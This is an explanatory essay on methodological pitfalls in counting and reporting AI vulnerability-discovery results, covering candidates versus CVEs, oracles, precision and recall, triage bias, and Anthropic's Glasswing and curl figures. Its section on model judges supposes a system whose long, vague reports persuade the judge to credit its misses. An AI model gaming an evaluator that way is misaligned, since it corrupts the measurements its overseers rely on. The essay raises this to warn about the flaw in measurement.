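# Methodological pitfalls in reporting AI vulnerability-discovery results

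## How AI vulnerability-discovery results are produced

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that attackers could exploit. Security researchers have long done it by reading code and running automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. In recent years they have added large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the volume of reports has grown quickly. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, counted 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had disclosed to open-source projects by 2 November 2026. To produce such a total, someone chooses which software to search, a model flags possible flaws, programs and people discard some of them, and the software's developers assess the rest.

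### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a bug, or program defect, that matters for security. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) maintains the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, such as CVE-2023-38545. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read data, alter it or stop a service. Many of the organizations that assign identifiers supply the affected software themselves, and when a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, the other organizations should normally agree. A CVE identifier therefore often reflects the judgment of the people who wrote the code.

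Severity is judged separately. Many organizations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CERT/CC's *CVSS Qualitative Severity Rating Scale* labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. Others rate severity by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, writes that his team does not believe in CVSS scoring and instead picks one of four levels. Raters can disagree about the same finding. When an Anthropic service scanned curl in November 2026, it rated one finding medium, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the curl team lowered the rating to low.

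Finding a vulnerability is also a different task from exploiting it, which means building a working attack. In early 2026 Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser into attacks that would read and write a file on the target machine. The model produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment where the team had removed some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox that limits the damage from such attacks.

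Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a study of the economics of AI bug-finding, complain that public debate uses the single word "bug" for all of this. Two terms are enough to make most of the distinctions. A candidate is a suspected vulnerability that a model or tool has reported but nobody has yet confirmed. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability when it passes a stated test or when a named party, usually the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the software), accepts it as a real security flaw.

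### From target to fix

A team's choices about where to look, and for what, shape its results. When Anthropic used Claude to look for flaws in Firefox, it chose the browser because its code is complex and among the best tested in open source. It started with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, partly because the team could analyze that component in isolation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of a later and stronger Anthropic model, explains that the team looked mainly for memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program reads and writes memory. It did so partly because tools can verify such flaws easily and the team had long experience with them. Permission also limits the choice of software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes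 closed-source software only where the company has authorization. A report that gives a total may not mention software that the team left out, or tried and gave up on.

Someone or something must choose which code to read within a target. For Mythos Preview, the team had the model score every file from 1 (nothing in it could hold a vulnerability) to 5 (for instance, code that parses raw data from the internet). The team then started with the highest-scoring files and worked down. If the money runs out before the search reaches a low-scoring file, the count omits any flaw in that file.

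The model then works inside a scaffold (often called a harness), the software that supplies it with instructions, tools, code and repeated turns. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold consisting of an isolated container with the program and its source code, a coding tool that lets the model read files and execute commands, and a paragraph of instructions that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability. The model identifies a possible bug, tests for it by running the program, and ends with either a bug report or a statement that it found nothing. One complete attempt is called a run. In Firefox, the first success came after twenty minutes, when the model found a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. That figure is only the time to one success. Runs that find nothing also take time and money, and a list of findings omits them.

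A run produces candidates, which accumulated quickly in the Firefox project. Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser while the team was still checking and submitting the first flaw. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or hypothesis before triage. A team that also counted repeats would report a larger number from the same work.

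The next step is often an automatic check using an oracle, the test that decides whether a finding is real. For memory flaws, the oracle can be AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs. Carlini and colleagues regard it as close to perfect for separating real bugs from imagined ones. It is of little use for a missing permission check, where the program does the wrong thing without crashing, so a campaign that relies on a crash oracle will tend to report memory flaws and miss other kinds. After this check, the Mythos scaffold sends each report to a second copy of the model to check whether the bug is "real and interesting", which screens out valid but trivial bugs.

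People then triage the candidates, sorting them into real, false, duplicate and unimportant. One Anthropic researcher reproduced the first Firefox flaw on a separate virtual machine, and two colleagues then confirmed it. For Mythos Preview, the company triaged every bug and hired professional contractors to validate the most severe ones before maintainers saw them. An acceptance rate calculated only from reports that passed triage measures the combined performance of the model, the scaffold and the contractors. The rejected candidates and the hours spent on triage may go unreported.

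The team then filed the flaw in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a proposed patch that Claude had written. The process can change even at this stage. Mozilla's engineers asked for the remaining findings in bulk, without individual validation, and helped Anthropic work out which kinds of crash were worth submitting. The later reports therefore benefited from advice that the first one lacked.

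Maintainers decide which reports to accept. Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, of which 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs. Carlini and colleagues describe all 112 as true positives. The figures of 22 and 112 can both be correct because they use different oracles. Every report identified a real bug, and about a fifth identified a security flaw. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was smaller at curl. Of the 45 that Anthropic's scanner reported in November 2026, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as "just a bug", found that three were not even bugs and judged one plainly wrong. Stenberg notes that curl will reassess a report if someone objects with a convincing argument.

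The last step is the fix. Mozilla shipped most of the Firefox fixes in version 148. Maintainers also repair ordinary bugs, so a fix does not show that a report described a vulnerability, and a report can be correct even if no fix follows. Fixes do affect who can check a claim, because Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws to keep attackers from using them. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it claimed were still unpatched, so outsiders could examine only the small remainder.

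### Precision and recall

Suppose a team makes 500 runs on one program. The model finds nothing in 300 of them and reports one candidate in each of the other 200. The campaign consists of all 500 runs, including the empty ones. Forty of the candidates are duplicates that share a root cause, or underlying defect, with another candidate, which leaves 160 distinct candidates. Expert reviewers serve as the oracle and find that 80 of these are real. Because the example is invented, we can also assume that the program contains exactly 100 real flaws.

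Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that the system found.

precision = 80 / 160 = 50%

recall = 80 / 100 = 80%

Small changes in counting affect these figures. If the team forgets to remove the duplicates, the denominator becomes 200, and precision ranges from 40% (if every duplicate repeats a false candidate) to 60% (if every duplicate repeats a real one). If a colleague deletes 60 false candidates before publication without reporting it, precision rises to 80%, although the model's output is the same. Precision can also be high when recall is low, since a system that reports a single flaw, correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

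Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint that reviews the published evidence on AI vulnerability research, therefore rate systems by precision, because someone can check every result a system delivers but not the flaws it misses. A tester can calculate recall only against a list of known flaws, either planted for the purpose or discovered earlier by someone else.

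### Four claims and the evidence for each

The weakest claim that a vulnerability report can support is that a system can find a certain kind of flaw at all. One verified case is enough, however many other runs failed, as long as the flaw is real and the model did not simply remember a published answer. But the case proves ability only at the task the model was given. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models the one function that contained a FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's Mythos announcement, with some context about it, and all eight spotted the flaw. He states plainly that this was not a test of end-to-end discovery. The models did not have to find the function among the thousands of others in an operating system.

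A claim that a system finds many flaws needs a count and a denominator. Pesoli and colleagues use the figure of 22 vulnerabilities from 112 reports to calculate the reviewer's workload, which is about five reports for each vulnerability accepted. The number of runs indicates how much searching the result took, and the amount of code (nearly 6,000 files in the Firefox case) indicates how densely the flaws occurred. Readers can't work out any of these measures from "thousands of vulnerabilities" with no denominator.

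To show that a system finds flaws cheaply, a report has to give the cost of the whole campaign, human work included. Pesoli and colleagues write the cost of one validated finding as

C_finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s)

where C_G is the cost of generating candidates, C_V the cost of validating them, N_c the number of candidates and π_s the fraction that prove to be genuine vulnerabilities. Writing patches and the maintainer's own review come on top. The validation term can be large. If each of the 112 Firefox reports took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking alone would have cost $5,600 to $56,000, or roughly $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The hours and wages are assumptions, so this is an estimate of scale and not a measurement. It is still enough to show why the price of a single lucky run says little: Anthropic put the run that found its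 best-known OpenBSD flaw at under $50, and the thousand-run campaign around it at under $20,000.

The claim that one system is better than another is the hardest to support. It requires a matched comparison, in which both systems face the same targets with the same budget and the same help, and the same oracle judges the results. Two batches of reports to the curl project do not meet this standard. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the project received five claimed vulnerabilities from Mythos in May 2026 and confirmed one, or 20%. In November, the project confirmed five of 45 from the Anthropic scanner, or 11%. The lower rate does not show that the scanner was worse, because the curl team had raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities in the meantime and the code had changed. Stenberg also did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the scanner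 used. With only five reports in the first batch, one different verdict would have moved its rate by 20 percentage points.

### Who publishes the results

Lbath and colleagues point out that many of the published results come from the organizations that build the systems. They therefore give the lowest evidence grade to a builder's own report, a higher grade to a report with details that others can check, such as named targets or advisories, and the highest grade to confirmation by an independent party.

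AI laboratories sell access to models, so they gain when readers credit a result to the model. Security vendors usually sell the system around it. Fort works for AISLE, a vendor whose product can run on models from different laboratories, and he argues that "the moat is the system, not the model", a conclusion that favors his company. His experiments and Anthropic's deserve to be judged on their merits, but neither party is neutral about how much the model contributes. Academics have less to sell but more reason to want a striking result. They also overlap with industry, and the economics paper lists a company among the affiliations of each of its three authors.

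Maintainers come closest to giving an impartial verdict, because they know the code and gain little from praising anyone's tool. But they review the reports unpaid, so they have an interest in receiving fewer and better ones. Stenberg says that curl now sets aside more far-fetched issues than it used to, and that this partly explains the low confirmation rate for the November batch.

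## What counts as one confirmed vulnerability

In November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities, 629 patched findings and 230 CVE records for a single program. The largest figure is 165 times the smallest, so a comparison of one system's candidates with another system's CVEs would mostly reflect the difference in what the two publishers count.

### Candidates, root causes and CVEs

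Suppose a function in a program copies a user's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking the name's length. Three features use the faulty function, and a model finds an input that crashes the program through each one. These three candidates share a root cause, so deduplication leaves one. The team submits one report, the maintainer accepts it as a vulnerability and publishes one CVE record, and one added length check fixes the flaw. The team would claim three flaws if it counted crashes, but only one if it counted at any later stage. If the programmer had instead pasted the faulty code into each feature, there would be three root causes and three places to repair.

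Sorting crashes by root cause is difficult to automate, so one shortcut is to group them by the line of code where the program failed. This can merge unrelated bugs. For example, Anthropic's list of CVEs includes a flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file belongs to the crash-detection tool, not to FreeRDP. The tool uses it to check calls to standard memory functions, so unrelated bugs can appear to fail at the same line. Grouping by line can also count one defect several times, because a defect can corrupt memory early on and cause crashes in several places later. A better test is to repair one defect and rerun all the crashing inputs. Inputs that no longer cause a crash probably share that root cause, although a very broad fix, such as refusing every file of a certain type, could hide other bugs as well.

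The number of CVEs can differ from the number of vulnerabilities, because a CVE record need not correspond to one finding. One FreeBSD finding on Anthropic's list has two CVEs and a title that mentions faults in two functions. At least three other findings on the list also have two CVEs. Anthropic also counts GitHub Security Advisories, which projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. It adds 503 of these to its 230 CVE records to reach 733 identifiers, but a finding can have one of each, so the total is not a count of flaws. Some flaws have no identifier because the maintainers shipped a fix without publishing an advisory.

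In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its work with outside partners, Anthropic wrote that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla grouped these bugs into far fewer CVEs, so counting CVEs would give a much smaller number. Anthropic also described the 271 as over ten times more than Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That multiple also depends on what is counted. The earlier batch consisted of 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. The increase was about twelvefold if the 271 bugs met the same standard as the 22, but 2.4-fold if they are closer in kind to the 112.

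### Project Glasswing's counts

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. A month later, it said that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders cannot count those, since the partners were searching their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a figure for each stage of that work.

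Most of the May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, which draws on a compilation by the software supply-chain company Echo. The May count of unchecked reports comes from Anthropic's update, and the November figures come from its dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
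| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check (part of the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Answered by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVE records | 27 | 230 |

Some maintainers ask for findings in bulk, and Anthropic sends these without an independent check. These direct reports made up 71% of the total in May and 63% in November, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. Most of the 5,087 "vulnerabilities" were therefore still candidates when Anthropic sent them. The dashboard doesn't show how many the maintainers accepted. Its "acknowledged" total includes every report that a maintainer has answered, even if the answer was a rejection.

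These distinctions are easy to lose in retelling. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes all 1,596 of the May reports as verified vulnerabilities that outside firms had triaged, although Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them unvetted. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that "disclosed" on this dashboard means "reported to maintainers", not "made public".

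Patrick Garrity, who has followed the project since its launch, is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has made only 7,349 of its 37,966 findings public. That figure is correct, but it is the number of entries in Anthropic's public ledger, and many of them reveal very little. Each entry contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that will let outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. Anthropic adds the affected project's name only after the period for private repair ends.

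Garrity's text lists 1,654 of the ledger's entries as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Subtracting both from 7,349 leaves 5,276, which Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes as the number validated as real, unique vulnerabilities, but removing duplicates and withdrawn entries does not validate the rest. The 5,276 entries consist of 4,866 that maintainers have received, 193 that Anthropic has yet to send and 217 with the status "fixed". The magazine also gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of the 37,966 candidates. It puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings, but the correct figure is 0.57%. Garrity's table lists 1,670 duplicates instead of 1,654, which would leave 5,260 entries.

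According to the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity misreads duplicates as a sign of delay, on the theory that other people find and fix a flaw while Anthropic is withholding it. Entries that repeat an issue already known from elsewhere are marked "withdrawn" instead. Entries whose details Anthropic has edited are also marked "withdrawn", because the edit produces a new hash, so the 419 withdrawals are not all false findings. Garrity also raises a question about the project's true-positive rate. The glossary explains that this rate counts duplicates as valid because it measures only whether a bug is real.

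The correct reading is still awkward for Anthropic, because it means the company had counted some bugs more than once. In November it had to lower its totals for reports sent and reports answered. Garrity puts the duplicates at 4.4% of all findings, but he divides them by all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic applies the label only to ledger entries, and duplicates make up 22.5% of those. The roughly 30,000 candidates outside the ledger may well contain many more repeats, but nobody has published a comparable share for them.

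The number of fixes also depends on the source. Garrity's 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the dashboard's total is 629. Two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 421 patched findings on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. Between the two reports, the number of fixes rose by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the ledger may lag because Anthropic usually waits around 45 days after a patch before revealing the details.

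Garrity's independent count of CVEs is more useful. He searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger, and found 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic. He says this is more than twice what Anthropic itself has disclosed, but he is comparing his CVEs with the 217 fixed findings. His total is 1.9 times the dashboard's 230 CVE records, and its scope is wider because it covers anything credited to Anthropic.

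### Why few fixes do not mean false findings

Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, so the share of reported findings that were patched is a fairer measure of what happens once a report arrives. That share is 12% (629 of 5,087). Garrity compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, including unreported ones, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%, and writes that these numbers look to him like "a staggering failure".

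Anthropic says the backlog exists because people cannot check findings as fast as the model produces them. In October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and said, in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings." It says it has also confirmed bugs that it has not had the capacity to report. (The magazine asked Anthropic about Garrity's November analysis and had no reply by publication.) A shortage of reviewers would account for most of the drop from 37,966 candidates to 5,087 reports, but not for the further drop to 629 patches, which happens after Anthropic has sent its findings.

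That second drop has other causes. Anthropic's policy normally allows 90 days before publication, and more than half of the reported findings entered the ledger after Garrity's September analysis, so many of them were probably still within that period. Some maintainers also fix flaws quietly, and Anthropic has to look for those patches itself, using Claude. For this reason, the security company Tuskira, whose study Help Net Security summarizes, treats the patch count as a lower bound. Maintainers are also short of time, and in May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. They may also decide not to fix a real bug, for example because normal use cannot reach the affected code.

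These reasons do not show that the unfixed findings are real, either. False reports also stay unfixed, and the total does not separate them from correct reports that have yet to be fixed. Some fixes also did not result from Anthropic's work. Garrity found 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic still considers the number of patches a slow but more reliable sign of impact than the number of findings its reviewers have confirmed. I think that is right for judging benefit to users, but comparing two systems' accuracy requires the maintainers' actual verdicts.

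### Severity is a separate measurement

Reviewers can agree that a flaw is real but disagree about its severity. In May, Anthropic reported 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software that its model estimated to be high or critical severity. Reviewers had by then confirmed that 1,587 of these were real, but rated only 1,094 (69%) of the confirmed ones as high or critical. Anthropic also counted 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported to maintainers, using Claude's ratings for the 175 sent without vetting and, for the rest, a security firm's or maintainer's rating where one was available.

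Echo compared ratings for the 27 findings that had CVEs in May. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, 15 high, four medium and none low. Maintainers and independent scorers rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. The number of high ratings was almost the same, but the two sides often disagreed about individual flaws. Help Net Security reports that 14 of the 27 ratings differed, and that the model's was too high in 13 of those cases. The model rated the other flaw, in the data-processing tool jq, too low.

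One of the changed ratings concerned Temporal Server, a program that runs multistep jobs for many groups of users. The model rated the flaw critical because an attacker could take control of other groups' jobs. The maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10. They pointed out that the attacker would already need to control a group holding a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only jobs the attacker already knew about. Those facts depend on how people set up and run the software, and a model that reads only the source code can easily miss them.

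Twenty-seven flaws is a small sample, and flaws that receive a CVE early may not be typical. But Garrity found a similar gap in a larger set in September. Among ledger entries rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Most disagreements seem to be small. In Tuskira's study, Anthropic's ratings matched the outside reviewers' exactly in well over half of cases and were almost always within one level. But a one-level difference between medium and high determines whether a finding is counted in a headline about "high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities".

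### The errors of different oracles

A crash reported by a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer is good evidence that a memory error occurred. It is weaker evidence of a vulnerability, because the tester may have called an internal function with data that the finished program would never pass to it. The checker also doesn't detect flaws that involve no memory error, such as the complete authentication bypass that Anthropic lists for the chat program Rocket.Chat.

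Another oracle compares the code before and after a fix. Two Airbnb engineers, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), used this method to build the test set in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, requiring each vulnerability to be present immediately before its fix and absent immediately after. They started with flaws reported by outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb staff, and 49 cases passed the check. Tying each case to a specific code change makes it hard to mistake an imagined flaw for a real one. The method leaves out unfixed flaws, and the engineers also had to exclude flaws whose fixes did not change the application's code. A patch that changes several things at once can also mislead, because a symptom may disappear for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

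Unlike those two tests, a maintainer's verdict takes account of how people use the software. But it depends on what the project considers a security problem, and it can change. When Garrity wrote his November report, the curl team had published 34 of the scanner reports, of which it had confirmed six, rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg counted five confirmed among all 45 reports. Either the team reversed at least one verdict or the two men counted differently, and a percentage based on the first count would already be out of date.

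Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge because it is cheap and can read any kind of report. In the Airbnb study, one model reviews the code without knowing about the flaw, and a second decides whether the first one's findings would have dealt with it. A real but different flaw earns no credit under this rule. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri caution that the judge is not neutral and that its accuracy limits the value of any score it produces. The effect can be written as

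measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of flaws that the system really found, s is the share of those that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of misses that the judge wrongly credits. Suppose that one system finds 70% of the flaws and another finds 30%, and that the judge has s = 90% and f = 10%. The measured rates are 66% and 34%, so a gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 32. The error is worse when the judge treats the systems differently. If the weaker system writes long, vague reports that persuade the judge to credit 30% of its misses, its measured rate rises to 48%.

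Models can also filter out false alarms before anyone counts them. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested three agent systems on warnings from conventional code scanners. In one example, a program stores a user's input under one label, retrieves a harmless fixed value from another, and runs a command with the harmless value. Two scanners report a vulnerability because they do not track which value came from which label. The best agent configuration cut the share of harmless test cases flagged as vulnerable from over 92% to 6.3%, but the paper warns that aggressive filtering can discard real vulnerabilities. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a team that reports only what its filter let through still needs to check a sample of what the filter removed.

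### Grading the evidence

Lbath and colleagues encountered all of these oracles in the published claims they reviewed. They grade evidence as E1 (the builder's own report), E2 (checkable details) or E3 (independent confirmation). A small sample, or a figure found only in secondary press coverage, needs further support before it counts, but a report that covers hundreds of results and states its denominator can count without it.

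Correctness has a separate scale, based on precision. Results are "below the bar" (C0) if most of them fail and "capable" (C1) if most succeed. "Expert" (C2) requires the success rate of a human expert, or about 90% where nobody has published one. The top category, C3, is for expert results on code that people and fuzzers have examined for years, and it requires more than the builder's word. A builder can report an excellent success rate that no one else has checked, and a single score would blur that distinction.

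The evidence grade records who confirmed a result, but the confirmers did not all apply the same test. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from the commercial agent Aikido Attack. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that RepoAudit reported. Companies that receive reports through the HackerOne platform judged 72% of 886 closed reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine. The first two systems rank as expert and XBOW as capable, although a confirmed bug is an easier standard to meet than a confirmed vulnerability. The Firefox reports from early 2026 would rank as expert if any real bug counted, but would score 20% and fall below the bar if only vulnerabilities counted.

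## How human selection and checking change the results

People usually influence a laboratory's or vendor's results at several points before publication. Human filtering means selecting or rejecting targets, runs or findings before reporting a result. Two published success rates may differ only because one team filtered more than the other.

### Where people intervene

Teams can filter results before the full campaign begins. Suppose a team briefly tries a system on 20 programs, finds flaws in eight, and then runs and reports its full campaign only on those eight. The published success rate is 100%, although the system succeeded on only 40% of the programs the team tried. Testing ten wordings of a prompt and publishing results only for the best one inflates the success rate in the same way.

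There are often good reasons for such choices. OSS Scanner, the free Anthropic service that scanned curl in November 2026, mainly accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), maintainers can also specify what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. This guidance should make the reports more useful, but it also makes a project with careful guidance an easier test for the scanner than a project with none.

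During a run, a researcher can stop the model when it follows a false lead, or restart it with a hint. For example, a researcher might start ten runs, abandon four that seem to be making no progress, and restart those four with the name of a suspicious function. If six of the ten completed runs find a flaw, and three of those six had the hint, then the system succeeded without help in three of ten starts. A report of "six successes in ten runs" leaves out the abandoned runs and credits the model with the researcher's choice of where to look.

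After the runs, people triage the candidates and choose examples to publicize, and that choice can mislead even if every example is true. When OSS Scanner launched in October, Stenberg credited it with helping to find several problems in curl, including one of the project's most serious vulnerabilities in years, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). A month later the service sent curl 45 reports whose severity Stenberg described as trivial. Publicizing only one of these results would not give a fair idea of the scanner's usual output.

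### Precision after triage

A short formula gives the effect of triage on precision. Let p be the share of a system's candidates that are real, s the share of the real ones that reviewers keep, and f the share of the false ones that they let through. Then

published precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Only p describes the system, while s and f describe the reviewers. Suppose systems A and B each produce 1,000 candidates, and 200 of A's and 600 of B's are real. A's reviewers are careful experts who keep 90% of the real candidates and only 2% of the false ones. They publish 180 real findings and 16 false ones, a precision of 92%. B's reviewers also keep 90% of the real candidates but let through 20% of the false ones. They publish 540 real findings and 80 false ones, a precision of 87%. A appears more accurate, although B's candidates were three times as likely to be real.

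A maintainer can still use the figure after triage to estimate how many of the incoming reports will be correct. A company that plans to use the model without the reviewers should expect p instead.

Anthropic's "true positive rate" for Project Glasswing is closer to p, because it is the share of reviewed candidates that reviewers confirmed. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) and rejected 367. The rejected candidates stay in the denominator, so triage did not inflate the rate. But someone had to choose those 6,376 candidates from a list of 37,966, so the rate may not hold for the full list.

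### The candidates that nobody reviewed

Anthropic employs six outside security firms to check candidate vulnerabilities. They try to reproduce each one, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. When Anthropic published its first counts in May, the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates. VulnCheck records the true positive rate at that time as 90.8%, which corresponds to 1,726 of the 1,900 reviewed.

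The other 21,119 candidates had not gone through this review. If none of them was real, the precision of the whole set would be

1,726 / 23,019 = 7.5%

and if all of them were real, it would be

(1,726 + 21,119) / 23,019 = 99.2%

Neither extreme is plausible, but the counts alone can't narrow the range. A narrower estimate depends on how closely the reviewed candidates resembled the rest. If Anthropic had chosen the 1,900 at random, the 90.8% would be accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

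The sample was almost certainly not random. Anthropic says that it gives priority to critical- and high-severity findings, and its figures fit that policy. In its May update, Anthropic gave the number of reviewed findings as 1,752 instead of 1,900, because the update counted only candidates that the model had rated high or critical. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives an approximate count for the lower ratings. (It is approximate because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 itself.)

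| Model's severity rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 (28%) | 1,587 (91%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | about 148 (0.9%) | about 139 (94%) |
| All | 23,019 | 1,900 (8%) | 1,726 (91%) |

Reviewers had examined more than a quarter of the high-rated candidates but fewer than one in a hundred of the others, which made up 73% of the list. It is hard to tell whether this imbalance raised or lowered the overall rate. The lower-rated candidates that were reviewed had a slightly higher rate, but there were few of them, and Anthropic may have had particular reasons for choosing them.

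Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates and rated 62.4% of those as high or critical, and Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 to get about 3,870. This estimate holds only if the 4,450 unreviewed candidates would be rated high or critical at the same rate. Otherwise, the number could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of them were, to 5,544, if all of them were.

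Further reviews have narrowed the possible range of precision only slightly, because the models keep adding candidates. The November figures allow a precision between 15.8% and 99.0%. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compares VulnCheck's criticisms with Anthropic's dashboard and notes that the 94.2% figure covers only about 17% of all findings.

Garrity finds it odd that the rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while the number of duplicates and withdrawn entries in the ledger was growing. Those entries cannot explain away the high rate. Suppose that all 1,654 duplicates and all 419 withdrawn entries were among the 6,009 confirmed findings. Removing the duplicates from both totals and treating every withdrawal as a false finding gives

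(6,009 − 1,654 − 419) / (6,376 − 1,654) = 3,936 / 4,722 = 83%

This is the harshest possible reading of those two labels, and probably much too harsh, because not every withdrawn entry was a false finding.

If the earlier verdicts stood, the firms reviewed 4,476 more candidates between May and November and confirmed 4,283 of them, or 95.7%. The Anthropic total combines the output of several Claude models, so the confirmation rate may have risen because newer models produced better candidates. It may instead have risen because Anthropic became better at choosing which candidates to send for review. The published totals fit either explanation, so the increase is weak evidence that the models improved.

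### What a random audit would add

A small random sample would reveal more about overall precision than thousands of additional reviews chosen by severity. Suppose that in May, Anthropic had drawn 200 of the 21,119 unreviewed candidates at random and reviewers had found 140 of them, or 70%, to be real. The 70% is invented for the example. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.064

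so the real share of the unreviewed candidates would probably lie between 64% and 76%. Adding the 1,726 findings already confirmed gives an overall precision of about 72%, with a range of 66% to 78%. The audit would have reduced the uncertainty from 92 percentage points to 12, in exchange for roughly a one-in-twenty chance that the true value lay outside the range. Whatever the reviewers found, the margin for the unreviewed candidates would have been no more than about seven points either way.

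The auditors must count every candidate they sample. Suppose they cannot build the software needed to test ten of the 200. Leaving those ten out could bias the result, because candidates that are hard to reproduce may also be more likely to be false. If the auditors report them as unresolved, readers can calculate the result twice, first assuming all ten are real and then assuming all ten are false. The two results differ by five percentage points. Auditors could also sample high-rated and low-rated candidates separately to get a rate for each group.

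The outside firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between May and November, so an audit of 200 would take them roughly a week. At the same pace, the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed by November would take more than three years.

### Why Anthropic's rate and curl's differ

By Stenberg's account, the curl team confirmed only 11% of the November reports, which seems to contradict Anthropic's figure of 94.2%. Garrity, working from curl's interim count, wrote that the result cast doubt on Anthropic's true positive rates.

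But most of the unconfirmed reports described real bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. By this measure, the curl result is only about three percentage points below Anthropic's figure.

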